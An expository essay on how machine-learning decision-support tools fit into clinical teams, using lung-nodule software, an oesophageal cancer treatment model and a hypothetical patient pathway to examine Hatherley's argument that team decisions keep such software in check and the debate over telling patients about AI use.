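# Medical machine-learning systems as parts of clinical teams

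## How machine-learning systems take part in clinical decisions

Machine learning is a way of making software without writing out the rules for the task. Developers collect past cases with known answers, and a training program adjusts a mathematical model until its outputs come close to those answers. In medicine, the cases might be CT scans on which radiologists have outlined tumours, or patients' records with the treatment each patient had. The trained model takes a new case of the same kind and produces a mark on an image, a probability, a category or a passage of text. A decision-support system is software that gives clinicians information, predictions or recommendations to use in making a judgement.

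### What goes in and what comes out

Software that detects lung nodules is a simple example. Nodules are small growths in the lung, usually benign but occasionally an early cancer, and on a CT scan they can be hard to tell from the blood vessels around them. The software marks what it classes as nodules and measures them. If the patient has an older scan, it also helps work out how fast a nodule has grown. *Committee discussion*, from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service in England on which technologies to use, reviews what the software adds. Five studies of people in screening programmes compared scan reading with and without such software. In nearly all of them, reading with the software was more sensitive but less specific, meaning that clinicians found more of the people who had nodules but also flagged more people who had none.

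A tool for cancer of the oesophagus (gullet) produces an output much closer to a decision. Described by Thavanesan, Naiseh and colleagues (2025) in *Oesophageal cancer multi-disciplinary tool*, it aims to predict which treatment a hospital's cancer team would choose for each patient. It uses information the team would already have: the patient's age, sex, activity level and other illnesses, and the tumour's stage, position and cell type. From this, a treatment model calculates a probability for each of four pathways: surgery alone, chemotherapy with surgery, chemoradiotherapy with surgery, and palliative care. If the model predicts palliative care, another model picks among five palliative options, and a survival model estimates how long the patient will live.

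The researchers trained the models on 953 patients from Southampton and tested them on 978 from Oxford. They measured performance by the area under the curve, the chance that a model ranks a random patient who had a given treatment above a random patient who did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. At Oxford the treatment model scored about 0.89 with each of three algorithms, even though Oxford's patients were much fitter (73% had the best activity rating, against 39% in Southampton). The palliative model scored only 0.71 to 0.74.

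A high score here means agreement with the team's decisions, not good patient outcomes. Thavanesan and colleagues describe cancer teams as overloaded, with two or three minutes for a case, and prone to inconsistent decisions. A model that learns from such decisions can learn their faults too. It can also suggest only a fixed set of treatments, which excludes chemoradiotherapy without surgery because the researchers had too few cases of it.

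Both of these systems end in something a person reads. Treatment delivery is different, because there a machine does something to the patient's body. A pilot at a London hospital trust, which NHS England's *NHS launches trailblazing AI and robot pilot to spot lung cancer sooner* (2026) announced in January, puts an informing machine and an acting machine side by side. Software from the company Optellum picks out the nodules most likely to be cancerous. Then, if the patient needs a biopsy, doctors use a robotic bronchoscope, a very thin tube that travels through the airways, to take tissue from nodules as small as 6 mm. The trust, Guy’s and St Thomas’ (2026), describes the bronchoscopy as a separate procedure. The robot here serves diagnosis, but it stands on the acting side of the line all the same, with a doctor in charge of it. (Some systems do act without a person approving each case,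 and they raise problems of their own.)

Systems also differ in whether they change after installation. A locked system gives the same output for the same input until its maker issues a new version. An adaptive system keeps adjusting itself as new cases come in. The oesophageal models are locked. They leave out immunotherapies that came into use for advanced disease in the UK from 2021, and will do so until somebody retrains the models. Test results for an adaptive system may no longer apply a year later, because the software may have changed. Kane, Su and Luz (2019), in *Potential Applications of Machine Learning at Multidisciplinary Medical Team Meetings*, pointed out that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, had not designed its traditional rules for such software.

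### One patient, from scan to treatment

Suppose a 67-year-old woman in England sees her family doctor about a persistent cough. NHS England's *Best practice timed diagnostic pathways* sets a target timetable for hospitals, with a diagnosis or an all-clear within 28 days of referral. Her chest X-ray looks abnormal, so she has a CT scan within 72 hours, and the scan shows a nodule.

By day 3 a radiologist or a lung physician has looked at the patient's scan and referral letter. They cannot rule out cancer, which would have spared her a visit to the cancer clinic. By day 6 she has met a specialist lung cancer nurse there, and the clinic has planned her tests. If a cure looks possible, these include at least a PET-CT scan, which shows how active the tissue is, and a breathing test. A doctor takes a biopsy, and a pathologist finds cancer in it.

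On day 21 her case goes to a multidisciplinary team meeting, where specialists meet on a schedule to jointly recommend treatment (in cancer care it is also called a tumour board). A lead clinician, a radiologist, a pathologist, an oncologist, the specialist nurse and an allied health professional such as a dietitian attend. They are a clinical team here because they share her care and depend on each other's work, though they work separately for most of the week. Kane and colleagues, who studied eight such teams in a teaching hospital and filmed 28 hours of their discussions, describe the meeting as the point where the team brings together results from separate departments and sets a new round of tasks.

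By day 28 she is back in the clinic, where a doctor explains the diagnosis and discusses the options with her. She can accept or refuse the treatment recommended at the meeting. The timetable also includes a conversation about her wider health, her practical circumstances and what matters to her. If she looks after a disabled husband and cannot be away from home for long, for example, that may decide the choice between two treatments, and it would not show up on a scan.

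Doctors find other patients' nodules by chance. NHS England describes the case of David Lindsay, who went to Guy's Hospital in September 2025 with a suspected blood clot in his leg. Imaging showed a nodule in his lung. A robotic biopsy confirmed an early cancer, and surgeons removed it.

### Where a system enters

Software can contribute before, during or after a human judgement, and any of these could happen in the woman's case. A program could analyse her scan before anyone opens it and move it to the top of the radiologist's list. A program could also show its marks on the screen while the radiologist reads the scan. Or the radiologist could finish reading first, then look at the software's marks to check for anything missed. The order matters because a radiologist who has already seen the marks can no longer give an opinion independent of them.

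Software could also support the meeting. Kane and colleagues suggest software that pulls the relevant text and images out of a patient's record, finds scans of similar past patients or identifies the current treatment guideline. The oesophageal tool can process a whole list of patients before the meeting, sort them by how confident its predictions are, and mark them with traffic-light colours, so that the team can discuss the low-confidence cases first and sense-check the others afterwards. The tool therefore directs the team's attention as well as offering an answer, which matters when the meeting has only a few minutes for each patient.

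*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) groups these arrangements by how the work is divided. The system may assist a clinician or act as a second reader; it may sort cases and decide which ones go to a person; or it may draft something that a person checks and signs off. Of the 140 studies reviewed, 88 concerned diagnostic interpretation and 26 concerned treatment decisions. Researchers therefore know much more about these systems' role in diagnostic interpretation, such as the radiologist's on day 3, than in treatment decisions, such as the team's on day 21.

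An installed system can also play no part in a decision. *Sociotechnical Challenges of Machine Learning in Healthcare and Social Welfare* (Reinmund, Kunze and Jirotka, 2026) collects examples of problems in gathering data, interpreting a tool's output and acting on it. In one hospital, the software produced medical histories for the doctors, who rarely saw them because overworked nurses had no time to print and deliver the reports.

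NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI)-derived computer-aided detection (CAD) software* (2023) gives official advice on programs that find and measure lung nodules. For people like the woman with the cough, whose symptoms suggest cancer, its *Recommendations* limit eleven named products to research. If she had come through a screening programme, her hospital could have used one alongside a clinician's reading, provided it gathered evidence on the results. The committee worried that more people outside screening have other lung diseases, which the software may mistake for nodules, and that false alarms would lead to needless repeat scans and anxiety. Optellum's program is not among the eleven, and several NHS organisations already use it.

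### Opacity, bias and misplaced trust

Four terms come up constantly in arguments about these systems.

A system is opaque when its users cannot tell how it reached its output. Reinmund and colleagues cite a study of radiologists who struggled when predictions differed from their own reading, because the interface showed them so little. If a program rates the woman's nodule as low risk and the radiologist thinks it looks malignant, the radiologist cannot tell from the rating alone whether the program has picked up something the radiologist missed or has missed something the radiologist saw. Thavanesan and colleagues avoided deep learning, the many-layered networks behind most image software, partly because they judged it "too opaque" for such high-stakes decisions. They chose simpler models and added a display of the patient details that pushed each prediction one way or the other.

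Algorithmic bias means that a system works consistently worse for some groups of patients than for others. The experts who advised NICE thought that nodule software might struggle more with subsolid nodules, which look hazy on a scan, and said that people of some family backgrounds are more likely to have them. If both points hold, the software will miss more nodules in people from those backgrounds. Nobody had measured this well when NICE reported, and NICE asked for research on these patients.

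Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output despite available evidence against it. For example, a radiologist may notice a faint shadow on a scan but dismiss it because the software has not marked it. Strong and colleagues list this bias among the documented risks of working with AI. They also found that explanations do not reliably correct it, and that in some experiments explanations led users to overestimate how certain the output was.

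Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a system's output in favour of human judgement even when the system is more accurate. For example, a surgeon might dismiss a well-tested risk estimate because a computer produced it. In the interviews for the oesophageal tool, one clinician said that some colleagues think AI is magical while others "don't trust it to do anything right". Reinmund and colleagues report that people also rely less on a tool once they realise it leaves out something they can see for themselves. Such distrust is not always aversion, because a surgeon who discounts a prediction when the patient is plainly frailer than the record suggests may be right.

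### How many clinicians use such systems

The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* questioned 1,692 US physicians in January and February 2026. Of those who answered the question about their own practice, 72% used AI for at least one purpose, up from 48% in 2024. (The association's headline figure of 81% includes the 9% who were unsure what their practice offered.) Most of this use was for reading and paperwork. The most common use was summarising medical research and standards of care (39%), followed by writing discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes (30%). Only 17% used AI to assist with diagnosis, up from 12% in 2024. These figures are self-reported and come from a voluntary survey.

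According to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices had reached 1,614 by September 2026, and none of them used generative AI, the kind that writes text. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* reports that specialties that work with images have the most devices on the list. The list shows which devices may be sold, but it is a poor guide to how much they are used. Doctors most often report using AI to write and summarise, and those jobs are largely done by generative AI, which the list does not include. A summary can still affect a clinical decision. If it leaves out the woman's kidney disease, the oncologist may plan her chemotherapy without knowing about it.

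### Decision-maker or contributor

Doctors' organisations tend to describe all this software as help. In the Royal College of Radiologists' *RCR responds to AI and robotic pilot to detect lung cancer* (2026), the college's president, Stephen Harden, called the London pilot a good example of how AI could improve care when it assists highly trained doctors. That description suits a program that marks nodules, but it is less apt when the oesophageal tool recommends a treatment with high confidence and a hurried meeting agrees in under a minute. The doctors formally made the decision, but the recommendation may have been more or less complete when it reached them.

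Some philosophers and safety researchers describe a medical machine-learning system as one contributor to a decision that several people make together, rather than as a decision-maker. They add that the team's habit of questioning its members also keeps the system in check. Their view implies that hospitals should test the software together with the people who use it, and that a harmed patient's complaint is about a joint decision in which the software had a part. If they are wrong, a clinician may be signing off on a decision that nobody examined, and regulators would need to hold the software to the standard they expect of whoever decides.

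## The argument that team decisions keep medical machine learning in check

The claim that a clinical team keeps its software in check comes from a dispute about whether doctors must tell patients when they use AI. In 2020 the bioethicists Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm proposed that patients should have a right to refuse diagnosis and treatment planning by AI. Patients can refuse only what they know about, so such a right seems to oblige doctors to say when they use AI. Hatherley (2024), in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*, uses the claim about teams as one step in arguing that doctors have no such obligation.

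### How teams came into it

Hatherley rejects the view that clinicians do something wrong if they let a machine-learning system inform their judgement without telling the patient, and calls this view the disclosure thesis. Hatherley agreed in an interview for the AITEC Podcast's *When Your Doctor Uses AI* that there are many reasons why telling patients would be good. The paper is only about whether a doctor who doesn't tell them falls below a minimum standard.

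One argument for the thesis is about risk, and Hatherley takes it mainly from the philosopher Maximilian Kiener. Kiener points to three dangers. Attackers could make the software misread a scan by altering it in ways no radiologist would see. The software could perform worse in a new hospital than in testing, and get worse again as patients and treatments change. And it could be biased against some groups of patients. A doctor could easily miss all of this, because the software is opaque and people watch a machine less closely once they are used to it. Kiener concludes that patients should hear about the risks.

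Hatherley thinks the danger from attackers is overblown, because people who tamper with medical images are mostly after insurance money and simple detectors catch them. Unreliable software is a real problem, but warning patients would not make it more reliable, so a hospital should either test the software properly or not use it. Hatherley's main answer to the worry about bias is that doctors are biased too. Nobody expects doctors to warn patients about their own bias, so it is a double standard to demand a warning only about the software's.

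Ploug and Holm think the difference in treatment is fair. By Hatherley's account, they argue that existing checks on human bias do not apply to a program's bias. Doctors often decide in teams, need the patient's consent, and study medical ethics and law. A biased decision can also lead to a lawsuit or damage their reputation.

### Three premises and a conclusion

Hatherley replies that most of these restraints, especially team decisions, also apply to the software. A decision-support system is a "sociotechnical agent", roughly a system whose effects depend on the people and routines around it, and at least one clinician always shares in its decisions. Because doctors make some decisions alone, Hatherley concludes that team decisions regulate the software more strongly than they regulate doctors.

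A team check is any step by which one participant in a decision can question, correct or block another's contribution. With that term, the argument runs:

1. Team decisions restrain the bias of individual clinicians.
2. Decision-support systems contribute to care only through a decision that they share with a clinician.
3. Whatever contributes only through a shared decision is subject to the team's checks.

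Therefore decision-support systems are at least as well regulated as clinicians.

Premise 1 comes from Ploug and Holm. Hatherley uses it, but in the same passage doubts that existing checks do much about doctors' implicit bias, because bias runs through the whole structure of health care. This doubt doesn't weaken the reply. If team checks work, Hatherley can say that they work on software too. If they don't, human bias is as unregulated as the software's, and it is still unfair to make doctors disclose only one of them.

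The doubt matters a great deal, though, to anyone who wants to tell patients that the team makes the software safe, because premise 1 has to be true for that purpose. Premise 3 has to be true for either purpose, because checks that worked on people but not on software would bring back the difference that Ploug and Holm described.

### Whether meetings correct their members

The best-studied team check is the multidisciplinary meeting in cancer care. *The Effects of Multidisciplinary Team Meetings on Clinical Practice* (Kočo, Weekenstroo and colleagues, 2021) reviews 41 studies of four cancers. In the studies that compared plans before and after the meeting, between 1.6% and 58% of plans changed. The averages were 16% for colorectal, 27% for prostate and 53% for lung cancer, though the lung cancer figure comes from only two studies. For cancers of the digestive system, *The Value of Multidisciplinary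 Team Meetings for Patients with Gastrointestinal Malignancies* (Basta, Bolle and colleagues, 2017) reports that meetings changed 18% to 27% of diagnoses and 23% to 42% of treatment plans.

Meetings change a lot, but it is much harder to say whether they change things for the better. Basta and colleagues looked for studies that compared the team's diagnosis with laboratory results or with what later happened to the patient, and found two, in which teams were right in 89% and 93.5% of cases. Those accuracy rates are good, but to know whether the meetings helped, we would also need the referring doctors' accuracy on the same patients. Kočo and colleagues point out a more awkward problem with the before-and-after studies, which is that the doctor who wrote the first plan often sat in the meeting, and in some studies the same doctors then judged how much the plan had changed.

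The survival results are more encouraging, but the evidence is weak. Twelve of the studies that Kočo and colleagues reviewed found that patients lived longer when a meeting discussed them, and three found no significant difference. Many of these studies compared patients from before and after a hospital introduced meetings, so other improvements in treatment could account for some of the difference. One covered 2001 to 2010, with meetings starting in 2007, and new targeted drugs arrived in the same years. Kočo and colleagues rated the evidence as low quality in two studies and very low in the other 39. A randomised trial would give better evidence, but it would mean denying some patients a meeting, which many doctors would consider unethical. Reviewers of lung cancer teams had reached a similar view by 2008, according to *The impact of tumor board on cancer care*, finding stronger evidence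 that meetings change treatment than that they prolong life.

It is reasonable to believe that meetings catch some mistakes. But these reviews do not show whether a meeting treats poor or Black patients more fairly than a single doctor would, because the outcomes they report are plans, tests, treatments, costs and deaths.

*Tumour boards and their quality of structures, processes, and team performance* (Schweiger, Grössmann-Waniek and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to doubt this argument. In one study it reviews, surgeons took up 47% of the speaking time, while nurse specialists and coordinators had between 1% and 4%. In another, non-medical facts about the patient were mentioned in fewer than one case in ten. If a surgeon wrongly assumes that a patient who lives alone could not cope with chemotherapy, the nurse who has met the patient is the person most likely to know this is wrong,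 but is also one of the people least likely to speak.

In defence of premise 1, some of the studies also show how a meeting corrects people. Schweiger and colleagues describe one in which treatment changed in 72% of cases, mostly because radiologists had looked at the images again. *The Impact of Tumor Boards on Breast Cancer Care* covers an American breast clinic where a second look changed the interpretation of the imaging for 67 of 149 patients. In both cases a colleague went back to the evidence rather than just listening to the first doctor's conclusion. Such a check could well catch a biased reading of a scan. It would do less about a biased guess at what a patient wants, because the people in the meeting have nothing to look at again.

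### A premise that is true by definition

Decision support, by definition, informs a judgement that a clinician then makes, so no finding about hospitals could disprove premise 2. A product that began treating patients without a clinician's approval would no longer be decision support.

Hatherley explicitly excludes adaptive systems and systems that deliver treatment, and notes that decision support makes up the vast majority of products on the market. This restriction is sensible for a paper, but problems arise when a hospital buys a product sold as decision support and assumes that the premise describes what happens on its wards.

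Software that sets the order in which a radiologist reads scans can harm a patient even if the radiologist reads every scan and makes every diagnosis. The order comes straight from the software, and no clinician judges whether the scan at the bottom of the list can wait until Thursday. If that patient's condition gets worse on Wednesday, the harm comes from the wait.

A shared decision can also be shared in name only. Ploug and Holm (2023), in *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis*, describe automation bias as the surrender of a doctor's independent diagnosis. If a doctor accepts whatever the system shows, the signed form still records a clinician's decision.

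Hatherley's reply to cases like these is that the hospital is misusing the system. If the output plays too large a role in the decision, the hospital should reduce that role or switch the system off. This is good advice, but it turns premise 2 into a claim about how hospitals ought to use the software. The conclusion then covers only systems that hospitals use properly, and someone has to find out which systems those are.

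### Being in the room

Premise 3 overlooks that software can be part of a team's decision without anyone on the team questioning it.

In the case of the woman with the cough, a program might rate her nodule as low risk, and the team would see that rating on the screen at the meeting. To check it, someone has to look at the scan or the biopsy result themselves and be willing to say the rating is wrong. If the radiologist had already seen the rating when reading the scan, and the other five people rely on the radiologist, then six people have agreed with the software and perhaps none of them has checked it.

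It is also harder for a team to question software than to question a colleague. A surgeon who doubts a colleague's opinion can ask for the reasons, and the colleague may reconsider and change it. Ploug and Holm point out that a locked system cannot give a second opinion on its own answer, because it would only repeat it. A display like the one in the oesophageal tool helps a little, because a team can see, for example, that the patient's age weighed heavily in a prediction and can object to that. The objection can change the team's decision about this patient, but the model will still handle age the same way for the next patient of the same age.

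Bias is especially hard for teams to catch because they discuss one patient at a time. The case for disclosure, as Hatherley sets it out, includes the point that many algorithmic biases show up only in statistics across large numbers of patients. A low rating for one woman's nodule looks the same whether the program is sound or rates nodules too low for everyone of her background.

Hatherley could correctly answer that human bias is just as hard to see in a single case. A doctor who takes some patients' pain less seriously than others' can have a plausible reason every time. But if teams miss both kinds of bias, this shows at most that doctors should not have to disclose one and not the other, and patients are no safer as a result.

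Hatherley has another answer, which is that algorithm aversion is most common among people with expert knowledge, so doctors may be more likely to act on their own biases than on the software's. Perhaps they are, but a general distrust is a poor filter. A doctor who ignores half of what the software suggests will ignore plenty of good suggestions along with the biased ones. Hatherley also acknowledged on the AITEC Podcast that people sometimes value a program's output above a human judgement, and knew of no study that had measured human and algorithmic bias side by side. (Experiments on how often clinicians catch a system's errors come later.)

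The word "team" also changes meaning during the argument. In premise 1, a team is several clinicians with different training, like the groups studied in the research on cancer meetings. When the team includes software, Hatherley requires only "one or more human clinicians", so a family doctor working alone with a risk calculator counts as a team. Studies of surgeons, radiologists and pathologists discussing a scan don't show how well a single doctor with a calculator corrects mistakes.

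The wider meaning of "team" also undermines the comparison with doctors. If the family doctor and the calculator form a team, then the doctor is also deciding in a team and is no less regulated than the calculator in that consultation. If they do not form a team, neither is subject to a team's checks.

The best reply is that, however many people are involved, a person must accept the calculator's output before it reaches the patient, whereas nobody checks a doctor working alone. This difference is real and probably the strongest point in the argument. Yet the person checking the calculator is the same lone clinician whose bias, according to premise 1, needed a team to restrain it. The clinician and the calculator may also share a bias. If the cancer team whose decisions trained the oesophageal tool had undertreated older patients, the tool would tend to recommend undertreating them too, and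 a doctor with the same habit would find its recommendation sensible. This illustrates error dependence, the degree to which two judges go wrong on the same cases.

### One tool in fifty hospitals

Even a team that checks carefully sees only its own patients, while a successful product is used in many hospitals at once.

A hypothetical triage tool sorts referrals to chest clinics into urgent and routine. Fifty hospitals use it, and each receives 1,000 referrals a year. One patient in ten belongs to a minority group, and one in ten needs urgent care both inside and outside that group. The tool identifies only 70% of urgent cases in the minority group, compared with 90% among other patients.

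| Urgent cases in the minority group, per year | One hospital | Fifty hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 10 | 500 |
| Missed by the tool | 3 | 150 |
| Missed if the tool worked equally well for everyone | 1 | 50 |

In any one hospital, the bias delays two extra patients a year. The tool also misses nine of the 90 urgent cases among everyone else, so nine of the clinic's 12 delayed patients are not from the minority group. Even a doctor who counted the misses by group would have only weak evidence of bias, because a fair tool would by chance miss three or more of ten urgent cases in the minority group about one year in 14. Among fifty hospitals using a fair tool, three or four would see this in any given year.

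The clinic's meetings would not help much, because the missed patients are at home on the routine list. If a doctor reviewed a random tenth of the routine referrals and recognised every urgent case among them, the hospital would recover about one of its 12 missed patients a year, and one from the minority group only about every three years. But the fifty hospitals' combined records would show 150 missed patients from that group where there should be 50, a difference too large to be chance.

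Something similar happened in the United States with a program that selected patients for extra care. It used past spending on a patient's health care to estimate how ill the patient was. Less money is spent on Black patients than on others who are equally ill, so the program gave Black patients lower risk scores. According to *The doctor's blind spot*, the program affected decisions about more than 200 million people a year. Ploug and Holm report that correcting the bias would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected for extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%. Researchers found the bias by analysing the program's scores across a large number of patients, which no clinical team does in a case meeting.

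A defender of Hatherley could reply that human bias is not confined to one hospital either. If fifty triage nurses had all picked up the same prejudice, they would delay the same hundred extra patients, and correcting them would take fifty conversations, whereas a developer could correct the tool once. This is a good reply, and software may even be easier to fix, but fixing it depends on someone who can see the pooled records. Hatherley recommends sound measures of this sort that are not team decisions, including audits for bias, monitoring after a product goes on sale and "silent" testing, in which a hospital runs the software on real patients without acting on the results.

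Hatherley also expects lawsuits and bad publicity to keep developers careful. The paper's example is Northpointe, whose program predicts whether people up for parole will reoffend. The company faced lawsuits and lost much of its reputation after allegations of racial bias. The threat is real, but it depends on someone finding out that a program was involved.

### What telling the patient would add

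Hatherley's two positions are in tension here. Lawsuits and reputation are more likely to restrain biased software if the people it harms know that their doctors used it. *Artificial intelligence in ultrasound* makes this practical case for disclosure, arguing that patients who know AI contributed to a scan can ask better questions, seek a second opinion and report errors that would otherwise go unnoticed. At present, patients rarely learn that AI was used. One patient's complaint would not expose the triage tool's bias, but complaints from fifty hospitals might prompt someone to check the records.

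Hatherley warns that disclosure could have the opposite effect. Hospitals and developers might use it to avoid accountability, by telling an injured patient that she knew about the software and agreed to it. On the podcast, Hatherley compared this to the terms and conditions that people accept without reading. The worry is plausible, though Hatherley gives no case where this has happened. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* replies that consent is a process, not a waiver of liability. A rule could require doctors to tell patients about the software and also state that doing so does not release anyone from responsibility. Hatherley is right to object to a hospital handing out a leaflet about bias when it should be measuring it.

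Much of the remaining debate is about whether the use of software is "material", meaning important enough to a patient's decision that the doctor must mention it. *Leveraging law and ethics to promote safe and reliable AI/ML in healthcare* explains that some American states base the test on what a reasonable physician would disclose, and others on what a reasonable patient would want to know. Hatherley relies on a comparison by the law professor Glenn Cohen, who points out that a doctor's advice also draws on half-remembered lectures and the last 30 patients the doctor saw, and that nobody thinks patients must be told about those.

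Hatherley adds that there is no evidence that patients turn away from doctors who use algorithms, but there is now a little. In research that Matulionyte presented on conference slides, all the participants wanted to know if an AI tool was reading their mammograms, and a significant number said they would opt out. In *Cautious optimism*, members of the public overwhelmingly expected doctors always to tell patients when they use AI. Both findings are based on what people say they would want, and people do not always act on that.

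Hatherley argues that even good evidence of what patients prefer would not settle the matter. In a homophobic society, many patients might refuse a gay doctor, but that would not oblige doctors to disclose their sexuality. This is a strong argument against letting prejudice decide what counts as material. It is weaker against a patient who asks whether anyone has tested the triage tool on people like her, because the answer affects how far she can rely on the result. *AI-Enhanced Healthcare* instead appeals to the doctor's honesty. A patient may care about the software but never ask about it because it has not occurred to her that there is any.

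The right to refuse has fared worse than the case for disclosure. Ploug and Holm based it partly on a right to act on rational concerns about the future, such as the fear that AI might take control of important institutions. Hatherley objects that this would let patients opt out of almost anything, including the way their insurer manages care. *Should we have a right to refuse diagnostics and treatment planning* (2020) also rejects rational concern as the basis, because someone would have to judge each patient's ideology or religion. It defends the right on grounds of autonomy and pluralism, but would limit it where a refusal causes the patient needless harm, costs too much or deprives other patients of care. *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care*, on systems that write text, separates refusal from disclosure. It argues that patients have strong claims over what happens to their bodies and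 records and weaker ones over the tools a doctor uses to think, but that doctors should still tell them about those tools.

The law is moving unevenly towards disclosure. In the European Union, patients who deal directly with an AI system have had a legal right to be told so since 2 August 2026, and Italian law requires disclosure whenever AI plays a part in a patient's care, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*. American law is closer to Hatherley's view. In Medical Economics' *Inside AI malpractice law* (2025), the law professor Sara Gerke says that informed-consent rules do not necessarily oblige doctors to disclose their use of AI in most cases, and suggests "proportionate transparency" as the fairest approach.

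Ploug and Holm have put more weight on the right to a second opinion, which they define as an assessment free from the influence of the treating doctor and the team. A second opinion therefore provides the independence that a team meeting may lack. It also lets patients keep the benefits of the software, which they would lose by refusing its use. Ploug and Holm argue that another AI system could give the second opinion, provided that its model is substantially independent of the first.

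That proviso is easy to overlook now that AI can produce a panel of opinions. In *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026), language models wrote opinions in the roles of several specialists and then combined them. The combined reports scored higher than the first opinion alone, but in each panel a single model played every specialist. A patient who wanted an independent opinion would need to find out which system her doctor had used and then use a different one.

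## What it means to call a medical system a sociotechnical agent

In a reply to Ploug and Holm, Hatherley relies on the phrase "sociotechnical agent" but says little about it. "Agent" suggests a participant whom colleagues could restrain, and "sociotechnical" suggests that the people around the software are part of how it works. There is much better evidence for the second idea than for the first.

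### Making a difference, having goals, taking blame

In the weakest sense, an agent is anything that affects what others do. A program that moves a scan to the top of a radiologist's list is an agent in this sense. So is a thermometer, because a nurse who reads 39.5 °C acts differently because of it. In a more demanding sense, an agent must have goals, working towards some result and trying another way if the first one fails. In the most demanding sense, the moral one, an agent is someone we can blame, because they could have understood the reasons against an action and held back.

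Something can be an agent in one sense but not in another. *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* discusses artificial agents that work with people towards a common goal, but assigns responsibility for moral decisions to the human. In *Where Algorithms and People Are Allies*, the philosopher of technology Grote (2021) calls diagnostic algorithms agents only because of their role in a diagnosis, and explicitly does not credit them with higher intellectual abilities.

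Hatherley needs only the weakest sense of "agent". The oesophageal tool has a share in the decision because a 90% prediction of palliative care on the meeting's screen can change what the surgeon proposes. This is true even though the tool has no desires and punishing it would make no sense.

Very little follows from calling a medical system an "agent" if the word only means something that affects what a team decides. A mislabelled blood sample also affects the team's decisions, but that doesn't mean the team will notice the error. Colleagues restrain each other partly because they have aims they can explain and want to avoid blame. The senses of "agent" that would support the argument about team checks therefore don't fit the software.

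The sense that involves goals fits better when software plans and acts in several steps. Suppose a hospital uses such a system to prepare the case of the woman with the cough for the team meeting. The system selects which records to open and which old scans to compare, then writes a summary. A clinician using a nodule detector judges one output, whereas a clinician approving this summary approves the last of perhaps a dozen choices, each of which depended on the one before. If the summary omits the woman's kidney disease, the cause may be an earlier choice about which records to open, which the oncologist never sees.

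Designers of these systems usually leave the final decision to a person. *Construction and prototype effect evaluation of a multi-agent collaborative system* describes a set of programs for operating-room nursing, matched to five nursing positions. The scheduling program weighs several objectives, simulates clashes and offers timetables, while nurses make the final judgement and carry out the work. This arrangement protects patients from a timetable that looks wrong, but it does less to recover a good option that the program discarded early, because the nurse never sees it.

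### Diagnosis as interpretation

Hatherley cites two papers for the phrase, one of which is Kudina and de Boer's *Co-designing diagnosis* (2021). It begins with an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched CT scans for lung nodules. The experimenters had put a 29 by 50 mm picture of a gorilla into the scans, and 83% of the radiologists did not report it. Eye-tracking showed that most of those who missed it had looked straight at it, but they were looking for nodules.

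Kudina and de Boer think a doctor interprets a patient much as a reader interprets a difficult text. To them, the idea that doctors are biased observers whose eyes should be replaced by more objective software misunderstands what a diagnosis is. They borrow from the philosopher Drew Leder a list of what the doctor interprets, which includes the patient's bodily sensations, her story together with the doctor's hunches about it, the findings of the examination, and the numbers and images that instruments produce. The doctor goes back and forth between these until they make sense together. For the woman with the cough, the nodule on the scan means one thing if she has smoked for forty years and perhaps another if she has just recovered from pneumonia.

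Every such reading starts from prior judgements. Kudina and de Boer take this point from Hans-Georg Gadamer, a German philosopher of interpretation, for whom a bias is first of all a prior judgement that gets understanding started. A doctor who hears "67" and "cough for two months" already has a few diseases in mind, and without them would not know what to ask next. People can become aware of such judgements and revise them, but they cannot get rid of them all. By the same reasoning, software will have biases too, because people designed it and trained it on particular records.

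One school of philosophy studies technological mediation, the way tools shape what people perceive and do without fully determining it. In *What is morally at stake when using algorithms to make medical diagnoses?*, De Boer and Kudina (2022) give the example of prenatal genetic testing, which supplies facts about a fetus and also gives parents decisions that earlier parents never faced. Diagnostic software similarly mediates a doctor's work by directing attention towards some signs and away from others.

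Kudina and de Boer give a good example of how a medical system can widen clinicians' attention. Researchers led by the dermatologist Philipp Tschandl examined how a program recognised pigmented actinic keratoses, a kind of sun-damaged skin lesion. Doctors tended to look only at the lesion, but the program's results also depended on the surrounding skin, where long exposure to the sun leaves traces. When the researchers taught medical trainees to look there too, the trainees' accuracy on these lesions rose from 32.5% to 47.3%.

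The narrowing is harder to measure. Software relies on recorded data, so a patient's own account can get less attention. Kudina and de Boer describe diagnosis with such software as a triad of doctor, patient and system, each shaping what the others contribute, and they warn that it could shrink to the doctor and the system. Patients would then have to bring up whatever the data leave out, and not every patient can. The woman who cares for a disabled husband may not think to mention him to a doctor who is looking at a risk score. Kudina and de Boer therefore treat drawing out such information as part of the doctor's expertise.

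Kudina and de Boer also recommend bringing in colleagues, and point to South Korean hospitals that began using software for cancer treatment in 2016. At least five doctors, junior and senior, compared the software's options with their own on a large wall screen. Kudina and de Boer report that this made the group less hierarchical, because junior doctors could openly debate both the recommendation and their seniors' ideas. Their sources are press reports, so this is little more than an encouraging anecdote.

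This account uses the word "bias" for two things that I would separate. A doctor's expectation that an old smoker's nodule may be cancer is useful, and Gadamer's point applies to it. A program that rates nodules too low in one ethnic group is simply worse for those patients. Kudina and de Boer suggest that doctors who notice a bias can compare it with their own experience, but that does not help with a bias that shows up only in pooled records. They also want doctors to treat the software as a "conversational partner", but this overstates what the software can do, because it cannot take up an objection.

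More importantly for Hatherley, most of what they say about teams is advice. They think it takes "active work to keep the diagnostic triad intact". Their paper supports the claim that software takes part in a shared process of diagnosis, but not the further claim that this process keeps the software in check wherever doctors use it.

### How clinicians come to rely on it too much

Hatherley's other source, Grote and Berens's *How competitors become collaborators* (2022), is even less reassuring. It gives four reasons why clinicians might rely on an algorithm more than they should.

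Grote's article suggests where false expectations of medical software could come from. In the famous studies from 2016 onwards in which algorithms matched or beat specialists, the specialists had to diagnose from images alone, without patient records or the chance to question the patient. A doctor who remembers only the result may expect the software to be just as superior on a ward, where the doctor has both and the software may not.

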